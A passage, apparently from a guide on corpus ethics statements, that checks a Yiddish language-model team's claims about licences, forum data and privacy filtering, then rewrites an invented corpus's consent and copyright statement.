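| *Lebns Fragn*, a magazine | 5.5 | 0.1% | Approval for non-commercial research |
| Translation of the Hebrew Bible | 3.7 | 0.1% | Public domain |

The team claims that more than 82% of the training tokens come from sources covered by agreements, open or public-domain licences, or site terms, but the table gives 81.5%. All the sources except the forums add up to 82.0%, so the team may have counted Hamaspik and yiddish.news by mistake.

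Half a percentage point makes no practical difference, but changing what is counted can matter more. The covered sources supply 80.2% when measured in words, because the books have more tokens per word than the forums do. English web text made up about 8% of the model's training tokens. If "training tokens" includes the English, the covered share falls to about 75%, though the team probably meant only the Yiddish corpus. The number of documents also needs an explanation, because the individual sources add up to about 112,000, while the stated total is 346,300.

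#### The books

Nearly all of the 82% depends on the agreement with the Yiddish Book Center. Katz and colleagues report that the center licensed its digital library specifically for training a model. That is far better evidence of consent than a general statement that the books were available online, and the center can confirm the license.

The agreement does not establish who owns the copyright in the books. Most date from the last 100 years, so many could still be in copyright, and the center may not own the rights. Some American books from that period are free to use because nobody renewed their copyright, but the team does not report how many books are in the public domain. If the center could not license the books still in copyright, the team would need fair use or another exception to use them, and the share that depends on such an exception could be far higher than 18%.

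The team could strengthen this part of its statement without publishing a confidential contract. It could give the date of the agreement, the uses the center allowed, and whether the center had checked each book's copyright or had only supplied the scans.

#### The news sources

The newspapers and the magazine supply less than 2% of the tokens. For the *Forward*, a reader needs the wording of the fair-use provision and the date the team read it. A provision that allows short quotations would not necessarily allow copying 10,300 articles.

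The team could have written to Hamaspik and yiddish.news to ask permission. Together they make up only half a percent of the corpus, so a refusal would have done little harm.

#### The forum posts

The forums, Ivelt and Kaveshtiebel, are harder to replace. Katz and colleagues report finding no other substantial public sources of informal, present-day Yiddish. Without the forums, a model trained mainly on books might learn to write in the literary style of the 1930s.

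The team tested different mixtures of other languages but kept the Yiddish text the same, so nobody knows how much the forums helped. Testing the model without the forum text might not have revealed the benefit anyway, because much of the test material is edited writing such as newspapers and Wikipedia.

Katz and colleagues also argue that both forums were already in widely used web corpora. Ivelt is the most common source in the Yiddish part of mC4, so the team was not the first to expose the posts. But this is weak evidence that the writers would agree to the use, since nobody appears to have asked them before adding their posts to the earlier corpora either.

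The privacy measures are stronger. Besides removing the account details and shuffling the posts, the team used filters to delete email addresses, web addresses, usernames, phone numbers and most other strings of digits. It repeatedly inspected samples and adjusted the filters. In the last samples, it found no explicit personal information that anyone could readily link to a forum user.

The size of those samples is missing, so readers cannot calculate how many problems might remain. The finding also concerns the people who wrote the posts more than the people they wrote about. Filters for fixed formats do not remove a neighbour's name or a story about a divorce, and readers may recognise the people described when a language has only about a million speakers.

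#### The release

The team released the model under a non-commercial licence to match the terms under which it got the books and the magazine. The licence also gives the forum users some protection against commercial use. The team calls the model "open-source", but "available for non-commercial use" would be more accurate.

Using the forum posts seems defensible for a non-commercial model, mainly because the team removed so much of the context and the posts had already circulated widely. The case would be stronger if the team had written to the two forums' administrators and posted a notice giving users a deadline for objecting, which would have been far less work than tracing every writer. The ethics statement gives no way to request removal and mentions no ethics board, so a reviewer should ask about both.

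Someone who believes forum users should always have a say will still object. The team could tell that reader in one sentence that sources with an agreement, a licence or relevant site terms supplied 81.5% of the Yiddish tokens, and that forums whose users the team did not ask supplied 18.0%.

### The invented corpus

In its original statement, the invented team said that staff consented and received a token incentive, and that the team followed privacy policies. The draft corpus had 52 million words, and the table shows how many the team could keep after checking each part.

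| Part of the corpus | Share of words in the draft | Words in the draft (millions) | Words kept (millions) | Basis for keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' articles | 26% | 13.6 | 13.6 | Licence from the news site |
| Freelancers' articles | 5% | 2.4 | 1.8 | Licences from the site or the writers |
| Public-domain books | 40% | 21.0 | 21.0 | No permission needed in the United States |
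| Uploader-labelled books | 17% | 9.0 | 4.2 | Labels that the team could verify |
| Books of unknown status | 12% | 6.0 | 3.0 | Public domain or the owner's permission |

The original statement gave the team no right to copy any of this text. The public-domain books needed no permission, but 60% of the words had no established basis for copying. The team could most easily get permission for the employees' articles, because one person could license them all. The books labelled by their uploaders looked safer in the draft, but the team had to drop more than half of them.

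The team kept 43.6 million words, or 84% of the draft. While it waits for the Indigenous council's answer about the three song collections, the total is about 43.5 million.

Suppose the news site charged no licence fee and agreed to the same uses as the freelancers, and the university's ethics board ruled the project exempt in March 2026. The team could replace its sentence with this statement:

> The corpus contains 38,600 news articles and 467 books, about 43.5 million words in total. On 20 April 2026, the news site's managing director licensed 37,500 articles, without a fee, for linguistic research, training a non-commercial model, and sharing with university researchers who apply. Freelancers wrote 3,500 of these, and we relied on the publisher's assurance that it could license them. Thirty freelancers licensed another 1,100 articles for the same uses, at $3 an article. Two employees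 exported the files before we had the director's permission. We paid the publisher $480 and the employees $240 for 30 hours of work at their usual rate of $24 an hour. The employees received the first $100 before the director knew. Of the books, 382 are in the public domain in the United States, 70 have Creative Commons licences that we verified, and 15 have their owners' permission. Forty of the public-domain books are still in copyright in the EU. We removed private contact details, read 300 articles chosen at random and 1,900 that were likely to be sensitive, and replaced the names of private people. Anyone named in the text can request removal through the project website. The university's ethics board ruled the project exempt in March 2026. The appendix gives the source and basis for use of every text.

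This version is much longer than the original, but every sentence includes something a reader can check. The university's research office can compare the licences and payments with its files, and anyone can look up the books' publication dates. When the team submits the paper, it should leave out names that would reveal its identity to reviewers, as ACL Rolling Review requires, and restore them in the published version.

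The weakest evidence is the publisher's assurance about the 3,500 freelance articles, which contain 1.4 million words, or about 3% of the corpus. A reviewer could reasonably ask that the research office inspect a random sample of the writers' contracts before the team shares those articles.
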